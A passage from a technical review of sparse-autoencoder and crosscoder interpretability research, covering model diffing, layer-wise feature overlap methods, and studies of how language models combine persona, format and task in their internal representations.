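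Two designs from 2026 reserve space in the dictionary for differences instead. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and prevent the exclusive ones from reading from or writing to the other model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than the standard design, but usually produced more false ones too. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering confirmed that both affect what the models write. But most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared in only some training runs.

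Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's vectors so little that representing the change barely reduces an ordinary crosscoder's loss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a loss term for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' vectors, and allowing only the non-shared features to contribute to that prediction. In ten fine-tuned models, this method found features that control the trained behaviour.

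### Should we expect the same faults between layers?

These tests all compare models rather than layers, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that the loss is the same in both cases. The arithmetic behind complete shrinkage and latent decoupling also doesn't depend on whether the vectors come from two models or two layers. We should therefore expect both faults in any crosscoder that uses the summed penalty across layers, though their size may differ.

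Shrinkage would make features seem to end earlier than they do. Suppose a feature fades over five layers with sizes 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the crosscoder would rebuild it with sizes 2.5, 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, and a researcher would conclude that it disappeared after the third layer. This could explain some of the sudden drops that Lindsey and colleagues saw in their decoder lengths.

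Decoupling would split one lasting feature into two, one for the early layers and one for the late ones. One feature would seem to disappear and another to appear, the same false turnover that a strict correlation threshold produces. Decoupling can't be happening to every feature, because the 18-layer crosscoder would then have lost its large advantage per feature. A limited dictionary also discourages it, since the second feature takes up space that another concept could use.

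BatchTopK should help between layers as well, but it favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models, for a total of 1.2, and so is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. With 18 layers, a feature that reduces the error by only 0.1 at each layer would total 1.8. A conjunctive feature that exists at just two or three layers would be at a serious disadvantage, even though it is the kind of feature we would look for to find where content and context combine.

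The results for the MLP need rechecking for the same reason. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty there too, and Minder and colleagues found that this penalty largely produced the similar three-way clustering of features between models. Some features that the MLP seemed to compute from scratch may have been weakly present beforehand. Latent scaling could reveal only some of these, because it looks for a feature along a known direction, and directions change much more across an MLP than between a base model and its chat version. A high ratio would still show that a feature wasn't new, but a low ratio could mean that the feature was already present along a different direction.

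Whether a crosscoder compares layers or models, it reads all its inputs together, so its firing strengths don't reveal which input made a feature fire. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model before and after further training. They fed one version's vector into both inputs, which works because the two versions' vectors differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. But different layers represent the same feature in different directions, so feeding layer 5's vector into the input for layer 12 would give the encoder something unlike its training data.

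*fmxcoders* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on layers, because it measured how much each layer contributes to a feature's firing. In standard crosscoders, decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature fired. Most features depended on a single part of the model and responded to surface patterns such as digits. The features that drew on several layers tended to represent recognisable concepts, such as US states and cities.

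This is almost the reverse of complete shrinkage, because the decoder lengths make a feature look more widespread than it is. For example, the encoder could detect a digit from the first layer alone, and the decoder could then add, at every later layer, whatever vectors at digit tokens typically have in common. The feature would have a substantial decoder length at every layer, even though the later layers have no influence on whether it fires.

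The proposed remedy makes each feature build its weights for the different layers from a small set of patterns that all features share. It also randomly hides layers during training, which penalises features that depend on only one. In tests on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B, these changes cut the reconstruction error by 25% to 50% and roughly doubled the measure of how far features draw on several layers. They also raised scores by 10 to 30 points in a test of how well features identify known concepts. The new crosscoders did better on that test than separate SAEs, which standard crosscoders had not matched.

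## What does feature overlap at each layer show about format, domain and task?

Researchers can find where a model combines a task with its context by comparing two prompts at each layer, using that layer's own SAE. This doesn't require matching features between layers. The measure is again Jaccard overlap, but here it compares the features that fire on two prompts, not the tokens on which two features fire.

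The experiment needs two kinds of prompt pairs. Same-task pairs differ in context, such as "What is the capital of France?" with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They show how much of the feature set stays the same when the context changes. Same-context pairs, such as the capital question and a recipe request that both ask for JSON, show how much stays the same when the task changes. If a model replaced its separate task and format features with conjunctive ones at some layer, feature overlap should fall there for both kinds of pairs, although it can also fall for several other reasons.

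### Varying language, script and wording

The most careful version of the experiment, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), treats language as the context. It uses 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so Karne could change the script and nothing else. Each sentence also had a paraphrase and was paired with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all of them through Gemma 3 27B and compared the features active on the last token at each of the model's 62 layers.

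| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap over all layers |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

The fourth row is the most informative because those texts have only their meaning in common. Their overlap falls in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. When only the language differs, the overlap is high in the early layers and declines through the second half of the model. Karne considers these late declines suggestive but not conclusive.

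Individual features show the same pattern. Karne took features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, and checked whether they also fired on other versions of the sentence. Between layers 16 and 53, the share of versions they failed to fire on fell from 14.8% to 7.3% for English paraphrases but rose from 21.0% to 30.1% for Serbian. Choosing features by their response to English and Russian puts Serbian at a disadvantage, but it doesn't favour either Serbian script. Even so, the miss rate for Cyrillic rose from 1.02 to 1.35 times the rate for Latin. One layer 40 feature for Olympic athletes fired on a sentence in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Deeper content features therefore seem to depend more on the context, though a weak signal that falls just below the SAE's threshold would produce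 the same result.

Two other studies broadly agree on the depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. In 1,403 cases where the output language could not change, patches from matched and shuffled donors began to have different effects at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, about halfway through the model. This suggests that the last token's vector starts to carry prompt-specific content around that depth.

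### Four prompts instead of two

A pairwise overlap can't tell us whether context features sit beside content features or whether the model has combined them. For that we need four prompts:

- **Neutral:** a filler request in plain text
- **Context only:** the filler request, with an answer in JSON
- **Task only:** the capital-city question in plain text
- **Both:** the capital-city question, with an answer in JSON

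Call the sets of active features at one layer $N$, $C$, $T$ and $B$. If task and context merely coexist, every feature in $B$ should also appear in at least one of the other sets. The features found only in $B$ are the candidates for conjunctive features:

$$B \setminus (N \cup C \cup T)$$

Here are two imaginary layers with the same features for the first three prompts. The letters stand for general features (g), context features (c), task features (t) and conjunctive features (k).

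| Prompt | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | g1, g2 | g1, g2 |
| Context only | g1, g2, c1, c2 | g1, g2, c1, c2 |
| Task only | g1, g2, t1, t2 | g1, g2, t1, t2 |
| Both | c1, c2, t1, t2 | g1, g2, k1, k2 |

At both layer X and layer Y, the combined prompt shares two features with the task-only prompt, out of six in total, an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap is also 0.33 between the combined and context-only prompts, and between the task-only and context-only prompts. But at layer X the combined prompt activates the ordinary task and context features together, while at layer Y it activates two features that no other prompt activates.

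Firing strengths allow a finer comparison. If $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on each prompt, its interaction is

$$I_j = a_j(B) - a_j(T) - a_j(C) + a_j(N)$$

If every active feature has strength 1, a conjunctive feature scores 1. A plain JSON feature, which fires on the context-only and combined prompts, scores 0, and so does a feature that fires on all four prompts. A feature that fires on the task, the context or both, like the result of an OR merge, scores −1.

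An SAE's threshold can produce a conjunctive feature even if the model has combined nothing. Suppose a feature's threshold is 1, and the encoder computes 0 for the neutral prompt, 0.6 for the task, 0.6 for the context and 1.2 for both. The feature fires only on the combined prompt, but 1.2 is just 0.6 plus 0.6. To catch such cases, researchers can calculate the interaction before applying the threshold. The encoder is linear up to that point, so its bias cancels out and leaves

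$$w_j \cdot (x_B - x_T - x_C + x_N)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's encoder vector and each $x$ is the residual stream on one prompt. In this example the result is 0. If the encoder had computed 2 for the combined prompt, the result would be 0.8, and the residual stream would contain something beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

Karne's dataset could be used for a version of this test, since any two sentences in any two languages make a set of four, but Karne reports only pairwise overlaps. The experiments below also compare prompts in pairs, or select features for one task or domain at a time. They can show that a model detects a context or that tasks share features, but not at which layer context and task combine.

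### Set size, chance and wording

Set size alone can change the overlap substantially. Sets of 60 and 120 features can't overlap by more than 60/120, or 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Suppose two prompts each activate 60 features at layer 5 and share 50 of them, for an overlap of 50/70, or 0.71. At layer 6, the first prompt again activates 60 features, but the second activates 120, including all of the first prompt's. The prompts now share 60 features instead of 50, but their overlap drops to 0.5.

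A change in L0 has a similar effect when both sets grow together. If two unrelated prompts share 20 features that fire on nearly everything, they overlap by 20/60, or 0.33, when each activates 40 features, but only by 20/140, or 0.14, when each activates 80. In the GPT-2 small collection, where L0 rises through most of the layers, an overlap curve would partly reflect the sparsity of the SAEs. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features at each layer, although with a cutoff of ten, a feature that slips from tenth to eleventh place counts as gone. They can also report the features gained and lost separately.

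The overlap expected by chance has to be measured on real, unrelated prompts, because many features fire on all sorts of text and random sets of features don't account for this. Karne's texts activated about 22 features each at layer 31, from a dictionary of 16,384. Two random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.001, but the unrelated sentences averaged 0.13 across layers, which is about five shared features for sets of 22. Karne found an overlap of 0.39 for sentences with the same meaning, or about 12 shared features.

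Chance overlap can be far higher when few features are in use. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.906 between nine tasks, but only 50 of the 4,096 features ever fired, and each task's set pooled many messages. If every task used a random 47 of those 50 features, two tasks would overlap by about 0.89, so the reported overlap is not strong evidence of a shared code.

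Token position also affects the comparison. In the models discussed here, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so if the JSON instruction follows the question, the question's tokens can't carry information about it. If researchers compare the last token of each prompt, one may be a question mark and the other the word "JSON", and many features respond to the current word. It is safer to put the instruction first and compare the same word in both prompts. The instruction still moves that word to a later position, so a filler sentence of equal length is a better control than no sentence.

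Even then, an apparent feature for the JSON format may only detect the word "JSON" in the prompt. Karne found that paraphrasing an English sentence in English lowered the overlap from 1 to 0.63, so wording alone can change which features are active. Researchers can phrase the instruction in several ways and keep only the features that respond to all of them. Tokenization was a smaller concern in Karne's data. The Serbian sentences averaged 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin script, but the difference in length explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

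### Is the effect of a format specific to the format?

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the presentation of 1,000 English prompts and compared the active features in 27 SAEs from eight models, ranging from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B. They compared features at the last token of the original text, even when the change had moved that token. Their format wrapper added simple framing to the text, such as "Prompt:" in front of it.

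| Change to the prompt | Overlap with original | Original features lost | New features among those active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.38 | 47% | 46% |
| Competing request, to be ignored | 0.36 | 49% | 49% |
| Instruction such as "restate and answer" | 0.39 | 45% | 45% |
| Format wrapper | 0.38 | 48% | 50% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 19% | 20% |
| Word replaced by a similar one | 0.78 | 13% | 13% |

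About half of the original features disappear and a nearly equal number of new ones appear, so the low overlaps don't come from a difference in set size. The loss also doesn't fit the idea that the model keeps its content features and adds a few for the format. None of these SAEs has a fixed number of active features, so new features don't have to displace old ones.

But the format wrapper had the same effect on overlap as an irrelevant sentence. Someone who compared only plain and formatted prompts would have found an overlap of 0.38 and might have attributed the whole drop to format. Replacing a name, which changes the sentence's meaning, preserved far more of the features.

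The changes were at least systematic. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that responded strongly and moved in the same direction in at least four of five variants. In new variants, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, versus 76% for random features from the same pool of strong responders. However, the sets selected for different changes overlapped by 0.35 on average, or about 10 features out of 20, so much of the response is common to several kinds of change. In Pythia, blocking attention to the inserted sentences removed more than 90% of their effect, which confirms that attention brings the context to the token. These figures pool several layers of each model, so they don't show at which depth the model detects a format or combines it with the content.

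In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for that depth in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and often give higher scores to answers with attractive formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type, and then remove the markup without changing the words. For each feature, they averaged the firing strength over all tokens in each version and took the difference. They ranked features higher if the difference was large and varied little from pair to pair.

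Sun and colleagues found that most of the 100 highest-ranked format features in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were in layers 0 to 3. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because the Llama Scope SAEs, which were trained on the base model, reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly in later layers. The search would have missed any format features there. Many of the features they found also respond to literal markup. One at layer 0 fires on double asterisks in any setting, and the plain versions of the text contain no asterisks.

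This is evidence of where a model detects formatting, but it doesn't show where the model combines formatting with its assessment of the answer's content. Format information that enters in the first few layers does affect the final score. Removing the ten highest-ranked features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points in a test where the wrong answer had the better formatting, and lowered it by 5.1 points when the right answer did.

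An instruction to answer in JSON is also a different kind of context from Markdown already in the text. A model can detect asterisks from the current token, but it has to interpret an instruction and carry that information forward to the answer. The early-layer results in the reward-model study may therefore be weak evidence about instructions.

### Do texts from one domain share features?

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) measured feature overlap among 1,000 texts from one domain. For each text, they averaged each feature's strength over the tokens, dropped features that are common in general text, and kept the ten strongest at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average overlap between two texts was low in the early layers, highest in the middle layers, and lower again in the late layers. They describe layers 0 to 4 as lexical, 6 to 18 as semantic,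 and 20 to 25 as specific to the input.

They keep ten features from every text, so set size can't explain the curve. But they report no matching curve for pairs of texts from different domains. Perhaps any two texts overlap most in the middle layers, and the peak reflects the SAEs or English prose in general. Karne's comparison of meanings has a similar peak and includes unrelated sentences, so it is better evidence that middle layers share the most content.

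Domain is also hard to separate from content. Two business articles are both about money, so a shared feature for company earnings may track their subject rather than the setting of a task. This caused errors when Shaheen and Mendelson used the features to detect texts from outside a domain. Their detector mistook technology articles for business news mainly when the articles were about earnings or acquisitions.

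Their further tests do show that the features carry information about domain. They recorded which features appeared in a domain's texts, then scored new texts by how typical their features were of that domain. Single-layer features separated texts inside the domain from those outside it with an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairs of features from neighbouring layers scored 0.92, and triples did no better. A pair doesn't have to reflect a causal link or a conjunction, though, because two features that both respond to business news will also occur together.

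In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same and varied the domain. The task was to recognise whether a question can be answered from the information given. They tested layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model on five datasets, which included text passages, equations with missing variables, and questions about real and invented celebrities. The best single features, selected on about 2,000 questions about text passages, were roughly 80% accurate on similar questions but transferred inconsistently to the other datasets. At layer 20, the features that worked well for equations and celebrities were not the ones that had worked best on passages.

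We would expect this pattern if each feature represented a combination of answerability and domain. We would also expect it if each feature detected a cue specific to its dataset, such as an undefined variable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need answerable and unanswerable questions in each domain that share the same cues.

### In-context tasks and factual recall

Some tasks depend on a rule that appears only in the prompt, such as "copy the word that followed this sequence earlier". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared four such in-context tasks in Gemma 2 2B: copying from a sequence, labelling word lists, applying rules about invented categories, and translating single words. For each task, it used 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, grouped into 1,000 families whose members share the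 same template, worked examples or rule.

They selected features that were active on the final token in at least 90% of all examples. In at least 90% of the families, a feature also had to be active on that token in at least 90% of the family's examples. This excluded features tied to a particular word or answer, and left 4 to 78 features per task in each of three SAEs of different designs, all trained at layer 12.

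In the TopK SAE, copying and word labelling had an overlap of 0.40. Their sets contain only 5 and 9 features, of which they share 4, and the highest possible overlap was 5/9, or 0.56. In the ReLU SAE, the largest overlap was 0.13, between sets of 25 and 78 features. These sets share 12 features, about half of the smaller set, so comparing 0.40 with 0.13 exaggerates the difference between the SAEs.

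No feature from these four tasks also appeared in the set for factual recall, where the model had to name the country of a city. Chance can't explain this, since the factual set contained 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's roughly 65,000 features, and a random set of 78 would include about 15 of them. But the selection rules differed. The factual features had to help change the answer from, say, France to Japan when researchers transferred them from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris. A feature that fires equally on both prompts can't do that, but the 90% rule favours such features. Hoang and colleagues limit the conclusion to the features they selected.

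Ablation showed that accuracy depends on the in-context features. Removing the nine word-labelling features from the TopK SAE's representation lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. For all four tasks in all three SAEs, removing the task's features lowered accuracy more than removing matched controls did, though copying accuracy fell only to 95.7% in the ReLU SAE.

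The experiment measures which features support an operation, not where the model detects a context. Because it covers only one layer, it also can't show where in the model a combination forms. Removing the same feature changed the output in different ways on different prompts, which hints indirectly that later layers apply a general operation, such as copying, to the content of each prompt.

Shared features don't always play the same role in different tasks. *PULSE* (2026) identifies features that indicate whether a worked example in a prompt will help the model. The largest overlap between two datasets was 0.112, for restaurant and laptop reviews, and every other pair was below 0.075. Of the features shared by exactly two datasets, 44% had conflicting signs, meaning they counted in an example's favour in one dataset and against it in the other. The figure was 61% for features shared by three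 datasets and 75% for those shared by all four. Random signs would give 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so a shared feature is only weak evidence that two tasks use it in the same way.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found the same mismatch in spatial reasoning between which features fire and which contribute to the answer. Different kinds of spatial task shared 12% to 18% of their features. Versions of a task in different languages shared some of the features that fired most often, but far fewer of those that contributed most to the answer. Measuring overlap by which features fire could therefore overstate how much computation two prompts share.

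### What one adjective does to the feature set

All these comparisons assume that the set of active features changes in proportion to the meaning of the text. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested that assumption in two ways in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and found that it mostly fails.

They began with human ratings of how typical something is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the features for "robin" should overlap more with those for "bird". In most categories, the overlap was almost uncorrelated with the human ratings. Overlap matched the similarity between the model's internal vectors better, but that similarity doesn't reproduce human judgements of typicality well either. Overlap recovered some category boundaries, though no better than the vectors did.

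Bolik and colleagues tested whether a noun keeps its features when adjectives come before it, using 200 sequences with up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain when "yellow" comes before it, with a few new ones for the colour. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features disappeared. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. A TopK SAE can't pass this test because its number of active features is fixed, so each new feature must replace an old one. But SAEs without that limit also lost many of the original features.

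Losses of 20% and 60% would mean overlaps of 0.67 and 0.25 if new features replaced the lost ones one for one. Mei and Ma found an overlap of 0.38 for a format wrapper, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and partly different models, but overlap can clearly fall that far without the model combining a format with a task.

In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the features lost at middle layers had been active earlier in the model, usually on the same noun. Around 80% of these had encoder outputs at the middle layers that were close to zero or just below the threshold, and few had strongly negative outputs. This suggests that many of the lost features weakened until they fell below the threshold, without being actively suppressed. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, probably explains only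 part of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends.

New features can cross a threshold just as easily, and the four-prompt design would then count them as conjunctive. The design therefore needs a control that replaces the JSON instruction with an irrelevant sentence. Suppose the combined prompt activates 12 features that the other three prompts don't, and the control produces 9 such features. Then probably at most a few of the 12 are specific to JSON. The remaining features should also recur when researchers reword the instruction and ask about other capitals, and they should show a clear interaction before the threshold is applied.

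## At what depth does a persona combine with the task?

A persona can affect almost everything in an answer, from word choice to what the speaker claims to be. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used SAEs to compare the features that fire when a model answers as itself with those that fire when it plays a character. Their comparison can't separate persona from task, so we also need Xu (2026), who applied the four-prompt design to personas and tasks in *As X, Do Y*. Xu compared whole residual-stream vectors instead of features, which can't reveal conjunctive features.

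### The features that speakers share

Danilov and colleagues studied the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 65,000 features at layers 9, 17 and 22, and collected 42,500 samples in three settings. In 7,500 samples, the model answered as the default Assistant. In 30,000, it was first told "You are X", where X was one of four personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or Poppy, a dog. In the other 5,000, it wrote a story about a character. The messages to the Assistant and the personas came from the same 100 everyday passages, rewritten to express 25 emotions, because the team expected emotional messages to bring out differences between speakers.

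They recorded features at the five tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's, and on the words "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. Between about 12,000 and 31,000 features fired there at each layer, so the team applied four filters:

1. The feature fires in at least 40% of samples at a separator token, or 60% at a pronoun.
2. It fires unevenly across six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and the stories).
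3. If it fires at a separator token, it still does so when the instruction has different wording, such as "Respond as" for "You are".
4. Steering with it has a consistent effect on what the model writes.

The steering test added or subtracted the feature's direction at twice its peak firing strength. It used four prompts about the Assistant's identity, four that assigned a persona and four that asked for a story, which gave 72 outputs in six groups of 12. A second language model compared these with unsteered outputs and described the change. A feature passed if at least 10 outputs in each of two groups showed the same effect. A human annotator agreed with the model's verdicts about 92% of the time.

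Passing this test is weak evidence on its own, because 40% to 72% of random directions also passed, depending on the layer. But at least 69% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across the groups, compared with at most 26% of the features. Some of the features also made a character behave like the Assistant, which no random direction did.

| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
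|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Tone features (a register, such as "childlike") | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept features (a subject, such as teaching) | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Features that make a speaker more like the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared by all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 |
| Shared by the Assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |

In the last two rows, a feature counts as present for a speaker if its average strength for that speaker is at least half its highest average for any speaker. The number of features present for all five speakers falls mostly between layers 17 and 22. Their share of the filtered features falls earlier, from 22% at layer 9 to 9% at layer 17 and 5% at layer 22, because many new features appear by layer 17. Most of these new features concern tone or a concept. At layer 17, Jamy has features for hard work and a gritty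 tone, while Poppy has features for young children and a childlike tone.

The model represents that it is playing a character before it represents most of the details. One feature at layer 9 fires in 7.7% of Assistant samples, in at least 90% of samples for every persona, and in every sample that requests a story. Subtracting its direction makes the model sound like an Assistant trying to play a part. Danilov and colleagues link this feature and a second one at layer 9 to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode.

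The personas also keep some of the Assistant's habits. A layer 17 feature that makes the speaker validate the user's feelings fires in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each persona. But features for the Assistant's traits and identity fire in at most 2.2% of stories, with one exception at layer 9. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played persona adds to the Assistant instead of replacing it, while story characters lack this Assistant core.

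They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs from another research group at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32. After filtering, 274, 314 and 417 features remained at these layers. The Assistant and all four personas shared 45, 17 and 10 of them. The Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the role-play setting, but only 0, 2 and 4 with the stories. The decline in shared features therefore isn't limited to Gemma or Google's SAEs, though this test used the same personas, messages and main filters.

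### How the filters shape the shared core

The second filter partly determines the result about stories. It measures how evenly a feature's firings are spread, using entropy. If $p_c$ is the feature's firing rate in category $c$ divided by the sum of its rates in all six, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \ln p_c$$

This score is 1 for a feature that fires equally often in every category and 0 for one that fires in a single category. The team dropped features that scored above 0.95. A feature that fires equally often for the Assistant and the four personas, but never in stories, scores 0.90 and is kept. If it also fires in stories, a fifth as often as for each speaker, it scores just over 0.95 and is dropped. So a feature that fires equally often for all five speakers can belong to the shared core only if it is rare in stories.

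The filter was meant to remove generic features, but it also makes the core smaller and the stories look more distinct. The steering results are better evidence that stories differ. Adding most Assistant-trait directions changed the personas but not the story characters, and the filter can't explain that difference. In Llama, none of the trait or identity features changed story characters.

The first filter matters more for finding where persona and task combine. A conjunctive feature, such as one for the robot answering a complaint about luggage, would fire on a small fraction of the samples, far below the 40% floor. The filters would therefore remove nearly any feature specific to one persona and one request. The remaining features can show where the personas separate, but not where a persona combines with a task.

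Danilov and colleagues also didn't link features between layers, so it's unclear why the shared core shrank. A shared feature at layer 9 may have split into separate features for the teacher, the robot and the dog. Shared features may instead have ended while unrelated persona features appeared, or a feature may have persisted but become more than twice as strong for one speaker as for another. Differences between the dictionaries could also contribute. Correlating the firing strengths of the 24 shared features at layer 9 with those of the features at layer 17, over the same 42,500 samples, would help to tell these cases apart.

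### Adding a persona effect to a task effect

Xu's prompts had the form "As X, do Y". In the smaller of two experiments, the personas were Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou. The tasks were to comment on universal basic income, write a haiku about Monday mornings and recommend a book. The neutral persona was "a thoughtful person", and the neutral task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision.

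Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token. The first subscript gives the persona and the second the task, with B for the neutral baseline. Xu defines a persona effect, a task effect and a combined effect:

$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$$

The interaction term is what the sum of the two separate effects leaves out:

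$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y = h_{XY} - h_{XB} - h_{BY} + h_{BB}$$

As in the four-prompt design, an SAE's encoder could show which features this vector affects, but Xu didn't use one.

To test whether the interaction affects the model's predictions, Xu removed it by replacing $h_{XY}$ with $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ at one layer and one token. The rest of the model then ran as usual. Xu compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified model over ten tokens of the unmodified model's answer.

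The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ in the unmodified model and $Q(w)$ its probability after the replacement, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the unmodified model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. If the replacement changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.04$. If it changes them to 15% and 85%, the divergence is about 1.40.

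The table gives Xu's medians for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The larger experiment combined eight personas, each described at length, with six tasks.

| Where Xu removed the interaction | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, 12 pairs | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| Last prompt token, 48 pairs | – | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
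| First token of the answer, 12 pairs | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| First token of the answer, 48 pairs | – | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |

At the last prompt token, removing the interaction changes almost nothing at layer 6 and a lot at layer 18. The layer 18 change is less than half as large in the bigger experiment, so its size depends on the prompts. It also depends on the model, since the medians on the 12 pairs were only 0.065 and 0.074 at layers near the middle of two Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters). Xu concludes that persona and task effects are approximately additive in the early and middle layers, at the last prompt token and the first two answer tokens.

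The vectors themselves fit this description less well. At layer 14 of Gemma, the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects had a median cosine similarity of 0.874. For a pair with the median cosine, the interaction, which is the difference between these two vectors, is at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.874^2} \approx 0.49$ times as long as the combined effect, whatever the length of the sum. At the first answer token the cosine is 0.935, so the interaction is at least 35% as long as the combined effect, yet removing it there raises the divergence by only 0.049. Xu suggests that the normalisation step before the next layer may cancel part of the difference, but didn't test this.

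### Has the persona reached the last token?

A second experiment makes the low divergences harder to interpret. For each of the eight longer personas, Xu chose marker words in advance, such as "scalability" for a software engineer. The model wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 persona–task pairs, with or without a change in layer 14 at the last prompt token.

| Condition | Answers with at least one persona marker |
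|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no change | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Interaction removed | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Task alone, without the persona text | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

The answers kept their persona markers about as often when the persona effect was removed as when the interaction was removed, so the 58.3% isn't evidence that the additive vector carries the persona. The persona text was still in the prompt, and Xu attributes the result to the model still attending to that text as it generates the answer.

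Xu also tried the reverse, inserting persona vectors into a prompt that asked for the same task from "a thoughtful person". Without any insertion, the median divergence from the persona answer was 3.05. Inserting the sum of the two effects at layer 14 lowered it to 2.84. Even inserting the true vector from the persona prompt lowered it only to 2.64, a drop of about 13%. Inserting the sums at up to nine layers did no better. At layer 14, the last prompt token evidently holds only a small part of what the persona contributes to the next ten tokens.

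The near-zero divergence at layer 6 could therefore mean that the model adds the persona to the task there, or only that the persona has barely affected the last token. If the persona hasn't changed that token's vector at all, then $\Delta_X = 0$ and $h_{XY} = h_{BY}$, so the interaction is zero by definition, even if the model later combines persona and task in a complicated way.

One control would do much to settle this. At each layer, Xu could replace $h_{XY}$ with the task-only vector $h_{BY}$ and measure the same divergence. Here are invented results for two models at layer 10:

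| Vector inserted at the last token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona effect plus task effect | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task effect only | 0.04 | 0.90 |

In model 1, leaving out the persona effect makes almost no difference, so the low figure for the sum is uninformative. In model 2, the persona effect matters at that token, and adding it to the task effect reproduces nearly all of the persona's influence. Xu doesn't report this control. Subtracting the persona effect in the marker test comes close to it, but only at one layer, and a count of marker words is a much cruder measure than a divergence.

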